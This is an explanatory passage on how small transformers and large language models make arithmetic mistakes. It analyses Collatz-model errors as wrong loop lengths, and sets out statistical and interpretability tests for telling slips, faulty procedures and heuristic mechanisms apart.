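For 53, one upward step gives 80, so *k* = 1. Halving then gives 40, 20, 10 and 5, so *k*′ = 4 and the answer is 5. A model that halves at most three times stops at 10, twice the correct value.

There is also a formula. Each upward step multiplies *n* + 1 by 3/2, because (3*n* + 1)/2 + 1 = 3(*n* + 1)/2. The answer, κ(*n*), is therefore

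κ(*n*) = ((3/2)ᵏ(*n* + 1) − 1) / 2^*k*′.

For 53, this is (81 − 1)/16 = 5.

The first loop length, *k*, is the number of 1s at the end of the number in binary, so 53 (110101) has one upward step and 27 (11011) has two. Finding *k*′ is harder, but Charton and Narayanan proved that the last *k* + *k*′ + 1 binary digits determine both lengths. An ending of 001 means one upward step and one halving, and 1101 means one upward step and two halvings. A random odd number has a given pair of lengths with probability 1/2^(*k* + *k*′), so a quarter of odd numbers have the pair (1, 1), and one in 32 has the same pair as 53.

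### One model for each number base

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57. Each model saw about 300 million examples, each pairing an odd number below a trillion with its correct answer, both written as digits in the model's base. The models had no other training and no built-in mathematics. According to Charton's lecture slides, *Mathematical Discovery*, each network had four layers for reading the number and one for writing the answer.

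The researchers then tested each model on 100,000 random numbers and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. There are 500 billion odd numbers below a trillion, so only about 60 of the 100,000 test numbers would have appeared in training. Memorised answers can't explain the best results, about 99.7 percent accuracy in bases 24 and 32. Accuracy was 37 percent in base 11 and only 25 percent in base 3.

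Accuracy rose in jumps during training, staying level for a while before each one. The levels were much the same in every base: 25, 37.5, 56 and 72 percent, followed by smaller jumps. At each level, a model got more than 99 percent of the problems right for some pairs of loop lengths and less than 1 percent for the others. It learned (1, 1) first, then (2, 1), then (1, 2) and (3, 1), and so on in order of *k* + *k*′. Each level is the sum of the probabilities of the pairs learned so far. For example, (1, 1) has probability 1/4 and (2, 1) has probability 1/8, which add up to 37.5 percent.

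Models generally did better with even bases than with odd ones. In base 24, the last digit alone determines a number's last three binary digits, because 24 is a multiple of 8. In base 27, just telling whether a number is odd requires all of its digits.

### Ratios instead of differences

The first clue to the errors was parity. Every correct answer is odd, because the second loop runs until it reaches an odd number. But the base-27 model gave 25,082 even answers, which made up 88 percent of its errors. A model that guessed parity at random would have given even answers in about half of its errors.

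Dividing each wrong answer by the correct one explained the surplus. Missing one halving doubles the answer, so the signed error equals the correct answer, whether that is 5 or 50,017. These cases would be scattered across a chart of signed errors, but their ratios are all exactly 2. Answers with two or three missing halvings have ratios of 4 and 8.

In base 27, 75.5 percent of the wrong answers were the correct answer multiplied by an exact power of two. These errors occurred on problems that needed more halvings than the model had learned. It had learned up to three halvings after one upward step, up to two after two upward steps, and one after three or four. When a problem needed more, the model answered as if it needed only the largest number learned for that many upward steps. For example, it would treat 53 as needing three halvings and answer 10. On such problems, 99 percent of the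 model's answers followed this rule.

The rule also predicts how common these errors should be. The table compares the measured rates with those calculated from the probabilities of the loop lengths. The second column lists the largest number of halvings a model had learned for one upward step, for two, and so on.

| Base | Most halvings learned | Accuracy, predicted | Accuracy, measured | Exact power-of-two errors, predicted | Exact power-of-two errors, measured |
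|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 37.5% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| 19 | 2, 1, 1 | 56.3% | 55.9% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| 27 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| 9 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 82.8% | 82.6% | 14.1% | 13.8% |

The percentages are shares of all 100,000 answers. In base 3, power-of-two errors make up only a third of the wrong answers, which is consistent with the rule. The base 3 model had learned only one upward step, so the rule predicts that two thirds of its errors will involve the first loop.

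These matches are much too frequent to be accidental. The correct answers typically have eleven or twelve decimal digits, so a wrong answer of roughly the right size would almost never be exactly double the correct one by chance.

### Why some answers are almost double

In even bases, the ratios again clustered at powers of two, but few matched exactly. The base-26 model made 10,675 errors, and the ratio was exactly a power of two in only 328 of them. In another 6,004, or 56 percent of all errors, the ratio differed from a power of two by less than 0.1 percent.

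The cause is a second regularity in the training data. Every answer there is an odd number, so in an even base it ends in an odd digit. Halving too few times gives an even number, but the model still writes an odd last digit.

For *n* = 266,757, one upward step gives 400,136, and three halvings then give 50,017. Suppose a base-26 model halves only twice and reaches 100,034. The table shows some ways the learned ending could change that answer.

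| Answer | Digits in base 26 | Ratio to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50,017, correct | 2, 21, 25, 19 | 1 |
| 100,034, one halving too few | 5, 17, 25, 12 | 2 |
| 100,035, last digit raised by 1 | 5, 17, 25, 13 | 2.00002 |
| 100,047, last digit raised by 13 | 5, 17, 25, 25 | 2.00026 |
| 3,847, last digit missing | 5, 17, 25 | 0.077 |

In base 26, about 80 percent of the near matches differed from the power-of-two multiple by 1, 13 or 169, in either direction. In base 38, the common differences were 1, 19 and 361. Apart from 1, these are half the base and the square of half the base.

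The 13 may come from how halving works in an even base. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) shows that each digit of the result is half the original digit, rounded down, plus half the base if the digit to its left is odd. If a base-26 model gets the parity of that left digit wrong, the digit of the result will be off by exactly 13. This error would also make an even last digit odd. Neither study tested whether this happens.

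The answer in the last row of the table is 13 times too small, but the model only stopped writing one digit early, at a point where the number ends in an odd digit. In base 26, 2,322 answers were close to a power-of-two multiple with one digit missing, and 215 had two digits missing. By Charton and Narayanan's count, near matches of all these kinds make up 81 percent of the errors in base 26, 82 percent in base 22 and 78 percent in base 38.

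### Too few upward steps

Most of the remaining errors come from the first loop. If the model takes one upward step too few, its answer is about 2/3 of the correct one, and if it takes two too few, about 4/9. Each halving it also misses doubles the result. The ratios of wrong to correct answers cluster at values such as 2/3, 4/3 and 4/9.

The base-26 model had learned up to six upward steps. The test included 1,545 numbers that needed more, and the model got all of them wrong. Of these wrong answers, 72 were close misses or near powers of two. Among the rest, 82 percent fitted six upward steps and one halving, sometimes with a digit missing. The share was 86 percent in base 38, 90 percent in base 19 and 92 percent in base 27. Most of these errors therefore come from running the longest first loop the model has learned and then halving once.

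These matches can only be approximate. For *n* = 27, two upward steps give 41 and then 62, and one halving gives 31. A model that takes only one upward step reaches 41, and half of that is 20.5. The model has to output a whole number, so its answer must differ slightly from 20.5. This happens whenever the first loop stops early, because stopping early always leaves an odd number.

The errors from two wrong loop lengths can also nearly cancel. Suppose a number needs eight upward steps and two halvings, but the model uses six and one. Omitting two upward steps multiplies the answer by 4/9, and omitting one halving doubles it, so the result is 8/9 of the correct value. An answer 11 percent too low might look like a poor estimate, even though the model got both loop lengths wrong.

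### Near misses in the best models

The base 24 model made a different kind of error. It gave only 243 wrong answers in 100,000. Of these, 111 were within 0.1 percent of the correct value, 204 within 1 percent, and 225 (93 percent) within 3 percent. In base 32, 93 percent of the errors were within 1 percent.

Wrong loop lengths can't explain such small errors. If the number of upward steps is wrong by fewer than twelve, wrong loop lengths put the answer off by at least 5 percent, and the smallest error comes from five upward steps and three halvings too few. Only about 24 of the 100,000 test numbers need more than twelve upward steps. The models must therefore have used the right loop lengths in nearly all of these cases and made a mistake in the digits.

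Charton and Narayanan give one such answer in full.

| | Digits in base 24 | In base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1 | 12,971,744,816,737 |
| Model's answer | 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 8, 8, 2, 20, 1 | 12,971,746,309,729 |

The model got the first five and last three base-24 digits right. Its answer is off by about one part in nine million, and the error is a multiple of 24³. In base 10, only the leading digits still match, so comparing the answers in that form would miss half of the pattern.

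On average, the base-24 model's wrong answers had 9.4 digits, with the first 2.1 and the last 2.3 correct. Two random odd numbers would share only about 0.1 final digits on average. A rough estimate could explain the correct first digits but not the correct last ones. This resembles the models described earlier, which combine an approximate total with an exact last digit.

The mistakes were also concentrated in difficult problems. Of the 243 mistakes, 210 were on problems that needed at least eight upward steps, although fewer than 1 percent of the test numbers did. The model never solved a problem that needed eleven or more. The correct answer in the table implies that its input needed nine or ten. But no known procedure predicts the wrong middle digits, and models using different bases gave different wrong answers to the same problems.

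Sorting these errors by distance would be misleading. A doubled answer has a relative error of 100 percent, but the rule predicts every digit. The base-24 answer has a relative error of about 0.00001 percent, but nobody can explain why its two middle digits are both 8. A study that counted only near misses as meaningful would discard the errors that have the most complete explanation.

### What the figure of over 90 percent includes

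In their abstract, Charton and Narayanan attribute over 90 percent of failures to wrong loop lengths in an otherwise correct calculation. No single table in the paper contains this figure. Exact powers of two account for 33 to 80 percent of errors in odd bases, and the share rises above 90 percent only when errors in the first loop are added. The two total roughly 97 percent in base 27 and, with near powers of two, about 92 percent in base 26.

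The claim does not hold for the most accurate models. In bases 24 and 32, nearly all the errors are close misses with the right loop lengths. The paper treats these models separately when it discusses power-of-two errors, but the abstract does not mention the exception.

The figure also includes many answers that the faulty procedure predicts only approximately. If a match must be exact in every digit, as in the tests in the previous section, too few halvings alone explain 75.5 percent of the errors in base 27 but only 3 percent in base 26. The explanation for base 26 could still be right, because the odd last digit is a well-supported reason for the difference and leaves only a few likely answers to each problem. But it adds to the original procedure, and the evidence for the combination is weaker than for a procedure that predicts a single number.

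### From answers to algorithms

The paper also claims to fully explain the algorithms the models learned. There is strong evidence that the models sort numbers by loop lengths, since this predicts which problems they get wrong, what answers they give and how often each error occurs. The evidence for how the networks do the sorting or the arithmetic is much weaker.

For 53, taking one upward step and halving three times gives the same answer as dividing 3*n* + 1 by 16 in one go. The two methods agree on every number the model treats this way, so wrong answers can't show whether a network runs anything like a loop. The researchers describe the models as learning a collection of separate functions, one for each pair of loop lengths.

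It is also unclear how a model that reads numbers in base 27 finds their binary endings. Charton lists this as one of two mysteries in an earlier set of slides, *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*. The other was why the models learn the endings in that order, which the theorem about binary digits largely answered. When the researchers trained similar models to convert between bases, the models succeeded only in a few easy cases, such as from base 4 to base 2, and almost all the others scored below 0.2 percent. This makes it less likely that the Collatz models first convert the number to binary.

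In a further experiment, the researchers trained models to give only the two loop lengths, without doing the arithmetic. In odd bases, these models always answered (1, 1) and scored 25 percent, although a base-27 model trained on the full problem behaved as if it could distinguish seven pairs. The researchers suggest that training got stuck because (1, 1) is an unusually good guess, with at least one of its two numbers right in 75 percent of cases. If so, the failure is better evidence about training than about what the successful models compute.

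Settling the matter requires looking inside the networks, as Gomezjurado did for a simpler task, a single step of the ordinary Collatz sequence on numbers up to 10,000. After 2,000 training steps in base 8, a probe could tell with 99.7 percent accuracy from the network's internal state whether the input was odd, though the model got only 38 percent of its answers right. Erasing this information lowered accuracy by up to 8.2 percentage points before the model had mastered the task, but by almost nothing afterwards. The part that reads the number had evidently organised useful information well before the part that writes the answer could use it reliably.

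That supports the idea that a model can contain more correct information than its answers show. It doesn't explain the results in odd bases, because in base 8 the last digit alone determines a number's parity and its remainders modulo 4 and 8.

### Earlier studies of divisors and matrices

Charton had already found rules behind the errors of small transformers. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained them to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. Three rules described almost all their answers:

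- The model gives the same answer to all pairs with the same greatest common divisor.
- It is right only for divisors built from the prime factors of its number base, such as 2, 4, 5 and 10 in base 10.
- For any other divisor, it gives the largest one it has learned that divides the correct answer.

The greatest common divisor of 45 and 60 is 15, but the base-10 model would output 5. For 14 and 21, it would output 1 instead of 7. This model got 84.7 percent of random pairs right even though it could find only 13 of the divisors from 1 to 100. The score is high because 61 percent of random pairs have no common divisor greater than 1. With longer training, some models also learned small primes that don't divide their base, and the other two rules still held.

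The rules depended on the training examples. When Charton trained base-10 models on the same number of examples for each divisor, they still sorted pairs into the same groups but kept changing their answer for each group. In one case, accuracy fell from 81 to 6 percent between one round of training and the next, because the model stopped answering 1 for the largest group. In base 1,000, the model eventually gave many different answers within one group, and the rules no longer described its errors.

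An even earlier study, *What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022), trained a model on symmetric matrices, which are square grids of numbers. A symmetric matrix describes a stretch by certain factors, called eigenvalues, along directions at right angles to each other, and the model had to find both the factors and the directions. For five-by-five matrices, it succeeded in 92 percent of cases, but its eigenvalues were within 1 percent of the correct values in 99.9 percent. Most failures occurred because the directions were not quite at right angles. For six-by-six matrices, only 43 percent of the solutions were acceptable, but the eigenvalues were still almost always right.

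A standard measure of how far the directions in an answer were from being at right angles predicted success or failure in 99.3 percent of cases. In all three studies, wrong answers preserved part of the correct solution, but which part depended on the problem.

### Limits for pretrained language models

Such a tidy diagnosis is less likely for pretrained language models. The Collatz models learned one task from examples that were always correct and in the same format, whereas a general model learns arithmetic from mixed text, and its errors can change with the prompt, as the dropped minus signs did.

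The regular errors of the Collatz models also depend on a particular mix of training problems. When Charton and Narayanan trained models on equal numbers of examples for each number of upward steps, accuracy in odd bases fell to about 1 percent or less. Nobody knows the mix of problems in a language model's training text as precisely, and researchers usually can't change it to test an explanation.

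The learned information may not carry over to other tasks either. When Gomezjurado took the part of a Collatz model that reads numbers and used it to learn greatest common divisors, accuracy reached 63.2 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for a model trained from scratch. The two tasks used different input formats, which may explain some of the gap.

Pretrained models have trouble with long procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), the gap in accuracy between arithmetic procedures of 5 and 95 steps was about 43 percent, averaged across models. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the models left out steps or made mistakes within them. The ratio test could help distinguish these cases. If a model that answers without written working leaves out halvings, its wrong answers should cluster at two, four and eight times the correct value. Mistakes in single digits would not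 produce those clusters.

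## Choosing between explanations that fit the same errors

If a model answers 824 to 478 + 356, when the correct sum is 834, the error fits three shapes: a near miss, a single-digit substitution and a lost carry. The model's other wrong answers can help show which description matters, but if a program has labeled 824 only as a near miss, nobody can use it as evidence about carries.

Counting labels isn't enough, though. Suppose the same model makes these four mistakes:

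- 478 + 356 = 834, answered 824
- 267 + 158 = 425, answered 415
- 365 + 472 = 837, answered 737
- 321 + 456 = 777, answered 787

All four answers have exactly one wrong digit, three lie within 10 of the correct total, and three fit a lost carry. A fault in a single digit fits the most answers, but a match with a lost carry is much stronger evidence, because a lost carry allows only one or two wrong answers to each of these problems, while a single wrong digit allows 26.

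### Comparing whole sets of errors

For each problem, the probabilities an explanation assigns to the possible wrong answers must add up to 100 percent, so an explanation that allows more answers gives each one less probability on average. If the errors are independent, multiplying the probabilities of the answers the model gave produces the probability of the whole set of errors under that explanation. Statisticians call this the likelihood of the explanation.

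The probabilities in this table are invented, but they follow the reasoning above. A rough estimate spreads its probability over the 20 nearest numbers, and a random digit fault over the 26 numbers with one digit changed. A lost carry puts nearly all its probability on one or two answers. Each explanation also includes a small probability for answers it can't account for.

| Sum | Wrong answer | Rough estimate | One digit replaced at random | Lost carry |
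|---|---|---|---|---|
| 478 + 356 = 834 | 824 | 5% | 4% | 45% |
| 267 + 158 = 425 | 415 | 5% | 4% | 45% |
| 365 + 472 = 837 | 737 | 0.01% | 4% | 90% |
| 321 + 456 = 777 | 787 | 5% | 4% | 0.1% |
| All four together | | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 390,000 | 1 in 5,500 |

Lost carries make the set about 71 times as probable as random digit faults do, and about 15,000 times as probable as rough estimates do. They are the best-supported explanation even though the last sum has no carry to lose.

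That result depends on the 0.1 percent allowed for stray answers. With 0.01 percent, the advantage of lost carries over random digit faults shrinks from a factor of 71 to 7, and with zero, the single answer 787 would rule out lost carries. Researchers should therefore set this allowance before they see the errors and report how much the result changes with other values.

A combination of explanations may fit the errors better than any single one. If 70 percent of the errors come from lost carries and 30 percent from random digit faults, the four answers become nearly five times as probable as under lost carries alone. But the 70 percent is an extra number that can be adjusted to fit the data. To make the comparison fair, one can choose the percentage using half of the errors and calculate the likelihood on the other half.

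Correct answers also help distinguish between explanations. Suppose a model also gets 50 sums without carries right. If random digit faults make 10 percent of all sums wrong, the chance of 50 correct answers in a row is about 0.5 percent. If the model's only weakness is carrying, it should get nearly all of them right. These 50 correct answers can therefore be stronger evidence than several wrong ones.

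The likelihood only ranks the explanations that someone has thought of, and the best of them may still be poor. One check is to simulate errors from the highest-ranked one and see whether they have the same spread of sizes and positions as the real errors.

### A test with a correct answer of 395

If two explanations give similar probabilities to every answer to the problems tested, it is better to choose new problems on which their predictions differ, because collecting more errors on the same problems won't separate them. For example, misses by multiples of 10 can come from a rough estimate joined to a correct last digit, or from a fault in the tens digit alone. The resulting errors usually look the same, but they differ when the correct tens digit is 9.

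The correct answer to 157 + 238 is 395. If the model's estimate is slightly too high, the number ending in 5 nearest to that estimate may be 405. If only the tens digit moves up by one, it goes from 9 to 0, since the two are neighbours on the digit circles that Levy and Geva found, and the answer is 305. Both errors are multiples of 10, but 405 is 10 too high and 305 is 90 too low.

| Fault | One step down | One step up |
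|---|---|---|
| Estimate off by about 10, correct last digit | 385 | 405 |
| Tens digit changes on its own | 385 | 305 |
| Wrong carry from the units | 385 | Impossible |

An answer of 385 can't distinguish the three faults, because all of them produce it. The last row depends on the choice of numbers. In 157 + 238 the units already carry, and adding two numbers can't carry more than 1, so a wrong carry from the units can't make the tens too high. In 152 + 243, which also equals 395, a false carry from the units would turn the tens into 10 and give 405, as the estimate does.

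A few errors are enough to distinguish the explanations. If 405-type and 305-type answers were equally common, five errors would all be 405-type only about 3 percent of the time. The test should also include the reverse case, where the errors fall below the correct answer, in case the model tends to guess high. For 162 + 243 = 405, a low estimate with the correct last digit gives 395, and lowering only the tens digit gives 495. The units produce no carry here, so a lost units carry can't affect the result.

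The test works best on models that write the whole answer as one token. A model that writes one digit per token has already written the 3 by the time it reaches the tens digit, so it can no longer answer 405. Errors collected for other purposes can also be used. If the correct tens digits are evenly spread, a tenth of all one-step changes to that digit are between 9 and 0, which puts the answer off by 90. A large collection with many answers off by 10 and none off by 90 would be hard to explain by faults confined to the tens digit.

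### How a bag of heuristics makes mistakes

In the bag-of-heuristics account, many neurons each raise the scores of answers that fit some simple rule, and the model has no fairly tidy method such as combining an estimate with a last digit or working column by column. To find these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one component with its activity during a different problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a component as important if this replacement moved the model towards the other problem's answer.

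A few attention modules copied the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, 1.5 percent of the total, were needed to get the problems right, and they fell into five kinds.

| Kind of rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
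| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | The result ends in 64 |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, raises the score of 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four numbers (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60 percent of its strongest responses were to problems that fit the rule. By this standard, 91 percent of the important neurons followed at least one rule. Many followed more than one, just as a wrong answer can fit more than one explanation. For example, one addition neuron most strongly raises the scores of the numbers from 250 to 259. The researchers' program labelled it both as a range neuron and as a neuron for a 5 in the tens place.

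Besides testing one rule at a time, the researchers took each problem the model had solved and switched off neurons from several rules that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both early and late in training. This is good evidence that the rules work together to produce correct answers.

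There is less evidence about wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues attribute failures to weak support for the correct answer, but they compared only 50 solved problems with 50 failed ones, and the difference in support was slight. They also measured support only for the correct answer, while the model gives a wrong answer only when that answer scores higher than the correct one. Explaining why the model wrote a particular wrong number would require measuring the support for that number too.

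Still, we can work out what kinds of errors such a system should make. Suppose for simplicity that only four rules matter for 226 − 68 = 158, and that each adds the same amount to an answer's score. The rules are that the result is between 150 and 180, is even, ends in 8, and has a 5 in the tens place. If one neuron fails to respond, some other answers tie with 158, and any small influence can decide between them.

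| Rule that fails | Answers that tie with 158 | How the errors look |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in the tens place | 168, 178 | 10 or 20 too high |
| Ends in 8 | 150, 152, 154, 156 | Small, with the correct parity |
| Between 150 and 180 | 58, 258, 358 and so on to 958 | Multiples of 100 |
| Even | None | No error, because numbers ending in 8 are even |

Most of these errors also look like mistakes in digit-by-digit calculation, because every three-digit answer in the table differs from 158 in a single digit. A pupil who borrowed for the units but forgot to reduce the tens would also write 168. So a bag of heuristics can produce the characteristic mistake of a borrowing method without any borrowing or carrying.

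A problem with the same result but no borrowing can separate a forgotten borrow from a failed rule about the result. For example, 279 − 121 also equals 158, so the same rules about the result apply. If one of them fails, 168 is still a likely mistake, but a forgotten borrow can't cause it. A researcher would need many such pairs of problems, because the rules about the numbers being subtracted differ within each pair and can also affect the answer.

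Another test uses remainders for unusual divisors, such as 8. If a model's rule for the remainder after division by 8 is strong and its rules for the last digit are weak, its wrong answers should often be off by 8, 16 or 24. About one wrong answer in eight would have the correct remainder by chance. A digit-by-digit fault tends to produce errors that are multiples of 10 or 100, but after allowing for that, it gives no reason to expect a higher share. A clear surplus would therefore favour the bag of heuristics.

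The 395 test can't settle this question. A rule for results between 380 and 410, combined with one for numbers ending in 5, would allow 405, and a neuron that wrongly favoured a 0 in the tens place could produce 305. The test would then show which kind of rule had more influence. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that put several digits in one token, and they caution that models with single-digit tokens may work differently.

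### Asking again, swapping and isolating

Whatever method a model uses, a wrong answer may be a slip or the result of a faulty procedure. Repeated sampling shows whether the same wrong answer recurs. The results need careful interpretation, because even a rarely used method is likely to appear in enough samples. A method that a model follows 5 percent of the time has a 91 percent chance of appearing at least once in 48 samples.

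In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) took 48 samples per problem and looked at how models set up word problems rather than at their calculations. With numbers in the millions, Gemma 2 2B set up 59 of 100 problems correctly in a single sample, and 94 at least once in 48. The model could therefore find the right approach to most of the problems, but we would need the share of correct samples on each problem to tell whether its failures were rare lapses.

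Swapping the two numbers is a cheap further test for addition, because the correct total and all the column sums stay the same.

| Fault | Answer to 478 + 356 | Answer to 356 + 478 |
|---|---|---|
| Never clears the carry | 934 | 934 |
| Moves the second number one place to the right | 5136 | 4038 |
| Occasional lost carry | 824 | Usually 834 |

If a model gets a random 5 percent of problems wrong, it should also get the swapped sum wrong in only about 5 percent of those cases. A much higher rate means that the errors depend on the numbers, though the sum may simply be hard. The same wrong answer in both orders is better evidence for a procedure. Different wrong answers don't rule a procedure out, as the shifted numbers in the second row show. They could also come from a bag of heuristics, because some of the neurons involved respond only to the first number or only to the second.

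A model can also get a calculation wrong because of the text around it. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by asking nine models to redo failed calculations in isolation. They started with 100 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, and replaced the numbers to make 5,000 variants at each of six number sizes. To separate calculation errors from reasoning errors, they had GPT-4o turn each failed solution into a short program. If the program gave the right answer, the reasoning was sound and the model had miscalculated or miscopied a number. This method was right in 197 of 200 cases checked by hand.

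They took the calculations that the models had got wrong in the two sets with the smallest numbers and asked the models to do each one without its story.

| Model | Numbers as long as the originals | Numbers from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 of 72 | 127 of 1,480 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 of 134 | 126 of 735 |
| Mistral 7B | 73 of 299 | 274 of 1,313 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 of 18 | 52 of 155 |
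| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 of 18 | 92 of 224 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 20 of 40 |
| All nine models | 190 of 760 | 1,092 of 5,543 |

The published counts don't specify whether the models' answers to these calculations were right or still wrong. The researchers write that the models did much better on isolated calculations, which makes sense only if the counts are of answers that were still wrong. If so, the models corrected 75 percent of the failures with the smaller numbers and 80 percent of those with the larger ones. A bug that depended only on the numbers would have produced the same errors again.

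Some of this improvement would occur with any change of wording. A model that was close to the right answer may reach it when the prompt changes slightly, and because the experiment retested only failures, it couldn't detect right answers that became wrong. As a control, the experiment could also retest calculations the model got right in the stories and count how many it now gets wrong. Putting the failed calculations into new stories would also help, since a model could have a faulty procedure that it uses only in word problems. The roughly one-fifth of calculations that apparently stayed wrong are the best place to look for bugs, especially if the model repeated the same number.

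Isolating a calculation also exposes copying errors. In one example, a model miscopied 1,337,042 as 13,337,042. If it then calculates correctly with the wrong number, its answer may look ten times too large even though its arithmetic is correct. Such errors appeared in 4 of 100 sampled answers by Qwen 2.5 7B when the numbers were in the millions, and none of the models made them when the numbers were below about 100,000.

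Having the model retry a step within its original solution has worked less well. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to detect likely errors from the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, and had the model redo only the steps they flagged. This corrected at most 11 percent of the wrong steps and spoiled none of the correct ones. The model never retried the wrong steps that the classifiers missed, so the figure isn't a fair measure of how many errors were slips.

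### How error rates grow with length

If slips are independent and equally likely at every digit, accuracy should fall by the same factor with each added digit. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that this pattern fits their results badly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts from eight repetitive tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list, usually with 200 samples at each length. All three models could reason before answering.

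Accuracy typically stayed near 100 percent for short problems and then fell steeply. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that a model pays a little attention to irrelevant tokens at every step, and that the resulting disturbances add up. Nothing happens until the total crosses a threshold, at which point a wrong token wins. With some further assumptions, this gives the accuracy for a problem of length *c* as

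*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The parameter *r* measures the amount of noise, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the correct one. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

*a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

The table uses this simpler form with an invented noise level of *r* = 0.0001. The last column assumes independent slips at a rate that gives the same accuracy for 100 digits.

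| Length | Accumulating noise | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 100% | 91% |
| 50 digits | 98% | 80% |
| 100 digits | 63% | 63% |
| 200 digits | 22% | 40% |

This seems to conflict with Bie and colleagues' finding that close carries within a sum fail almost independently. Both can be true if the failure rate is about the same throughout one sum but higher in longer sums. Their test would not have detected this increase because every sum had exactly 15 close carries.

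The formula fitted almost every combination of model and task, but it failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. Their new prompt avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into a list of digits and work through them in a set way. Accuracy then followed the formula. This supports their suspicion, but the new prompt also made the model write down every intermediate result, which could have removed the irregularity even if the model had not been switching methods.

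The shape of the curve is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because the formula has two adjustable parameters and a version in which the disturbances are unrelated to one another fits equally well on average. An experiment on multiplication provides more direct evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to label each digit to mark its place, it became more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro was without labels, so some of its errors evidently came from losing track of places.

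A bug can also make accuracy fall with length. Suppose a model ignores every carry. With random digits, a column produces no carry 55 percent of the time, so the model gets 55 percent of one-digit sums right, 30 percent of two-digit sums and 17 percent of three-digit sums. Independent slips with a 45 percent error rate per digit would produce the same curve. The difference appears only when one splits the sums of each length into those with and without carries. A model with the bug gets every sum without carries right and every other sum wrong, while random slips cause errors equally often in both groups.

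### When errors and correct answers may have different causes

All these tests reveal something about how a model makes mistakes, but they may not show how it gets other problems right. A model could solve most addition problems by an exact method and guess roughly when that method fails. Its errors would then look like estimation errors, and a researcher who studied only those errors would conclude that the model adds by estimating.

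Evidence from inside models gives some reason to think that the processes behind right and wrong answers are often related. Nikankin and colleagues found that models used the same kinds of rules on problems they failed as on problems they solved. When Zhou and colleagues removed particular wave components from a network that added well, its errors took the same form as those of intact models. Wen and colleagues could make correct digits wrong, and the reverse, by pushing the internal state in one direction. The experiments that located separate digit circuits are less helpful here because they used only sums that the models got right.

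Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from Gemma's internal state whether the first digit of its answer would be correct. The classifiers were right more than 90 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. Those trained on plain sums still reached over 80 percent on steps in word problems. Something inside the model must therefore differ between right and wrong answers. But most of these classifiers worked by reading two digits, the one the model was about to write and the correct one, and checking whether they agreed. The two digits can disagree at the end of a process that is otherwise the same for right and wrong answers.

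The best answer to the objection would be to work out how a model gets its correct answers, predict where that method must fail, and then look for those failures. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, did this for a very small, single-layer transformer they had trained to add five-digit numbers. The model had seen about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

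They concluded that the network works out each digit of the answer from three pieces of information:

- the last digit of the sum in that column
- whether the next column to the right carries by itself, adds up to 9, or does neither
- whether the column after that carries by itself

To test part of this account, they disabled the attention modules one at a time. Disabling the one that seemed to add the digits raised the error measure on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. They also disabled all the attention modules at individual steps. At one step, this produced 97 answers in which only the ten-thousands digit was wrong, and the next most common combination of wrong digits appeared 7 times. Damaging one step of the working method thus caused mainly single-digit errors.

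This method can pass a carry through one column that adds up to 9, but not through two in a row. It should therefore solve 45 + 55 = 100 and fail on 445 + 555 = 1000. The researchers report that they predicted this weakness from their analysis before testing for it. The network did well on sums like the first and badly on sums like the second. Another network with a different random starting point, training method and answer format had the same weakness.

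The prediction was about which sums the network would get wrong, and the exact wrong answers are less certain. For 555 + 446, which equals 1001, Quirke and Barez's published pseudocode gives 0001. The later study *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* describes the same network more simply, as using only the carry from the neighbouring column, and gives the network's answer as 0901.

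| Method | Answer to 555 + 446 | Sums it gets wrong, with random digits |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the next two columns | 0001 | 1.35% |
| Uses only the next column | 0901 | 17% |

The later study also reports that the network is 99 percent accurate. That fits the first method much better than the second, which would be only 83 percent accurate. Both methods would have trouble with this sum, so their overall failure rates are more useful here for telling them apart.

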